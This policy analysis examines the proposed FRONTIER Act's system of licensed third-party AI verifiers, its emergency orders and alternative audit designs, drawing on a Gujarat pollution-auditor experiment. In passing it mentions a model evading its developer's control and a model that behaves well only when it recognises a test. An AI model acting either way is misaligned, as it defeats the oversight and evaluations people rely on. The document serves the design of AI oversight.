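The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have private bodies, called independent verification organisations, check developers' safety claims. These organisations would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The requirement to hire one would apply only to developers that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. Verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough.

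A licence applicant submits a plan covering its tests, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe fixes, and its staff's qualifications. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The developer then chooses a licensed verifier and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules, but the verifier must report any material limit on what it could see. The verifier also covers models that the developer uses only internally, which China's filing system leaves out.

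At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so officials do not have to rely on the developer's account of it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will deal with any faults. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether the developer's response is adequate, and the developer must send that judgment to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

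No step in this sequence requires the developer to make the recommended changes. One clause calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is in the provisions on verifiers' licences and probably applies to the verifiers themselves.

### From a 72-hour referral to an emergency order

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that determines a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The 72 hours begin when the verifier makes its determination, not while it is still investigating an alarming result. Developers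 must separately report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too immediate to wait. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

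This timetable would strain a small office. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses day 45, the provisional order lapses, however serious the danger, and the Secretary can issue neither a final order nor a second provisional order on the same facts.

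The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding, so a department that never published any could skip the assessment. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. But at a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and share the information behind the order, protections that Anthropic lacked in the Fable 5 dispute. The bill would also stop other officials, including the President, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still be able to repeat the Fable 5 directive by giving a different reason, such as diversion to a foreign military.

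### An unfunded office and a stalled bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft put the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, in charge of licensing verifiers. It authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, at least six times its present funding. The centre could also charge fees to verifiers and large developers, and pay technical experts above the civil-service scale. As Transformer noted, the draft did not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations either.

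The later bill drops the money and the special pay, and does not mention the testing centre. Its only fee covers the cost of registering developers. It creates the Under Secretary's post through a line in its list of definitions. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is named after this weakness.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and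 Commerce Committee.

In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) reports, without giving a source, that the committee's chair said that month the bill would no longer advance. Faisal also describes a revised outline from the sponsors that includes an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed official and corrective orders for developers that leave serious risks unaddressed. Those changes would fix two of the bill's weaknesses. The bill expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

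The bill would also affect the state offices if it passed. It would bar states from imposing their own transparency, verification and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists the California and New York laws among the bill's targets. State attorneys general could ask for copies of the federal reports. But Cal OES and New York's new office would probably lose most of the filings they are now learning to handle, before the federal office had any experience of its own.

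### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and no outsider can catch mistakes. The memo proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements.

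A centre would assess the model and send its findings to officials with security clearances, who would make the final decision. The government already uses outside assessors this way when approving cloud services for its own use. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still have to set the standard and know enough to question a centre's findings.

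The centres would be less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would select the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre that found the NSA's benchmark badly designed would have to criticise part of its main customer. The memo also concedes that another layer of review takes time and resources. If the government kept its 30-day access period, each day the centre spent on its assessment would leave officials one less day to consider it.

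### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes keeping private auditors but no longer letting developers choose them. A federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditing firms, accredit those that met them, and assign a firm to each audit. Developers would opt in to the fees that fund the system. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight themselves, so Congress should ensure they can at least oversee private auditors.

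Accrediting and assigning auditors does not give anyone power over a release, so Congress would have to decide separately what happens after a bad audit. The fee is also opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out. Customers or insurers might press it to join, but that would do little about a model it uses only internally.

| | Licensed verifiers | Research centres | Clearinghouse |
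|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer, from the licensed firms | The Defense Department | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays | The developer | The federal government | Developers that opt in, through industry fees |
| Who sees secrets | Verifiers see the developer's unredacted files but have no right to classified material | Centres have secure facilities for both kinds | Auditors would need the developer's files, and clearances for classified material |
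| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, in emergencies only | Federal officials with clearances | Accreditation adds no power over releases |
| What the agency must still do | License and check verifiers, read reports, defend emergency orders | Set the standard and weigh the findings | Accredit, assign and check auditors |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. The experiment took place in Gujarat, as did the inspection experiment described earlier. The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

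The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system, while the other had several changes made at once for two years. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so an auditor could not win work by being lenient. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, whatever the result. Engineers then did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random fifth of the audited plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

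Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the false reports came mainly from the incentives rather than from incompetence or a few dishonest firms.

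The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because chance determined which plants got the new system, the reforms very probably caused both effects. The experiment cannot separate the effect of randomly assigning auditors from that of central payment or back-checks. The cuts probably also depended on the regulator's power to punish plants, which gave plants a reason to care about an honest report.

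The FRONTIER Act would give AI verifiers much the same incentives as the usual system in Gujarat gave auditors. The developer chooses the verifier and pays it, and there are so few developers that losing one client could ruin a verifier. The bill forbids making an auditor's fee depend on the result of the annual compliance audit, but leaves the equivalent rule for verifiers to the Under Secretary. The threat of losing their licence might not be enough to keep verifiers careful, since Gujarat's auditors also needed the regulator's certification and most of them still produced flattering reports.

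The clearinghouse comes closest to Gujarat's reformed system, except that plants there could not opt out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could use the conflict-of-interest rules to require fixed fees or regular changes of verifier. Random assignment would be harder to reconcile with a clause that requires the developer to retain its own verifier. Another drawback is that a verifier needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, so an assignment of two or three years might be a reasonable compromise.

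### What a second AI auditor could check

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit. Verifiers can check some AI findings in a similar way. If one verifier reports that a model refused 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests, another can rerun the test on the same version with the same settings. Two honest verifiers using different samples of requests could easily get results a percentage point or two apart, but a second result of 80% would need an explanation.

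The judgement that the FRONTIER Act requires is much harder to repeat. The verifier must decide whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose the benefits are worth $10 billion, and the main danger is that the model helps someone start a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 calculates an expected loss of $1 billion and passes the model. Another who puts it at 1 in 100 calculates an expected loss of $100 billion and fails it. No agreed test can show which is right, so their disagreement is not evidence that either has been dishonest.

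An office could still back-check the measurements behind such a judgement if verifiers had to report them separately and keep the model version, prompts and test settings. To check the judgement itself, the office could have a second verifier work from the same evidence before seeing the first one's conclusion, much as King County's food inspectors scored the same kitchen separately. Disagreements between the two would show where the standard is vague, but financial pressure might push both towards the lenient answer. Central payment may matter more for AI than for pollution, because back-checks can catch fewer of the false reports.

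### Speed, pay and distance from politics

Private firms can hire specialists quickly and pay them more than the government does. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that verifiers would have more expertise and capacity than Commerce, and that competition would give them a reason to improve. Fathom, which advocates private verification, adds that competing firms can improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change a law.

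Speed is a better reason to use outside reviewers than pay. A government office may need years to obtain new posts, while a firm with a contract can start recruiting at once. Congress could raise government salaries, as the Great American AI Act draft proposed for technical experts, and this would cost little if limited to senior researchers.

Fathom also says verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, but the FRONTIER Act protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, verifiers might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection leaves the threat of losing a licence as their main incentive to be careful.

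Private reviewers would also have some distance from politics. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) contrasts this with direct regulation, under which the White House could interfere as it did with Fable 5. But he notes that under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would still make the decision. The Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. A verifier's signed report would at least leave a record that officials could not quietly rewrite.

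Sexton lists two drawbacks of private verifiers. They could become rubber stamps for the developers that pay them, and they would find it harder than an agency to get classified information. A verifier might therefore pass a model without knowing that intelligence agencies had seen a hostile group trying to use it for an attack. The research centres largely avoid both problems.

All three designs could weaken the government's own testing skills. If verifiers pay better and do the interesting tests, the best government testers will join them, and the officials who stay will mainly read other people's reports. In a few years, those officials might not be able to tell a demanding test from an easy one. An agency could limit this by keeping a small team that runs some tests itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre already has such a team, but the bill gives it no role.

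Sexton's most serious criticism is that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act draft requires anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. The FRONTIER Act makes developers explain how they decide whether to deploy a model but leaves the decision to them. Since verifiers may report only every six months, a model released a month after one report could be in public use for five months before the next. If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent catastrophe, the developer could publish its response and leave the model in use.

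Defenders could answer that no model has to wait for a reviewer under this arrangement, which is a real advantage while the government has so few of them. If a decision were mandatory, the government would need enough staff to make it on time and a default rule for missed deadlines. Sexton accepts part of this cost, since he wants at least $100 million a year for the testing centre whether it reviews models itself or relies on verifiers. He also wants checks to continue after release because he considers a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

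### Licensing verifiers as casework

If outside firms ran the tests, the Commerce Department would have the new job of deciding which firms to license. Suppose the founders of an applicant firm all left the same AI developer last year. An officer logs the application and checks that the plan is complete. An investigator finds out whether the founders still own shares in the developer and who else funds the firm. An engineer judges whether the firm's tests would catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A lawyer then decides whether the firm is "independent" under the regulations and writes reasons that could withstand a court challenge.

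The office would still have work to do after issuing a licence. If five developers were large enough to need verifiers, it would receive at least ten assessments and ten responses a year, along with 20 summaries of internal risk, five compliance audits and five registration statements. That makes at least 50 documents, or about one a week, not counting incident reports or disputes over redactions. The office could back-check a random fifth of the verifiers' reports, only two a year, by using its power to order extra assessments. A firm that wrote two reports a year would have about a 36% chance of at least one back-check.

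The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. The same applies if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The office therefore needs staff who know the current state of AI testing and can investigate failures. If only two firms held licences, revoking one could leave several developers without a verifier, so officials would have a reason to overlook its faults. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number and independence of verifiers, so Congress would at least learn of the problem.

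A shortage of staff could also keep the system from starting. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for deciding an application. Developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the office licenses the first one with room for clients, so if the office never had the staff to license anyone, they would never have to hire one. Even if the office licensed such a verifier on the day its rules were due, the first six-monthly report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.
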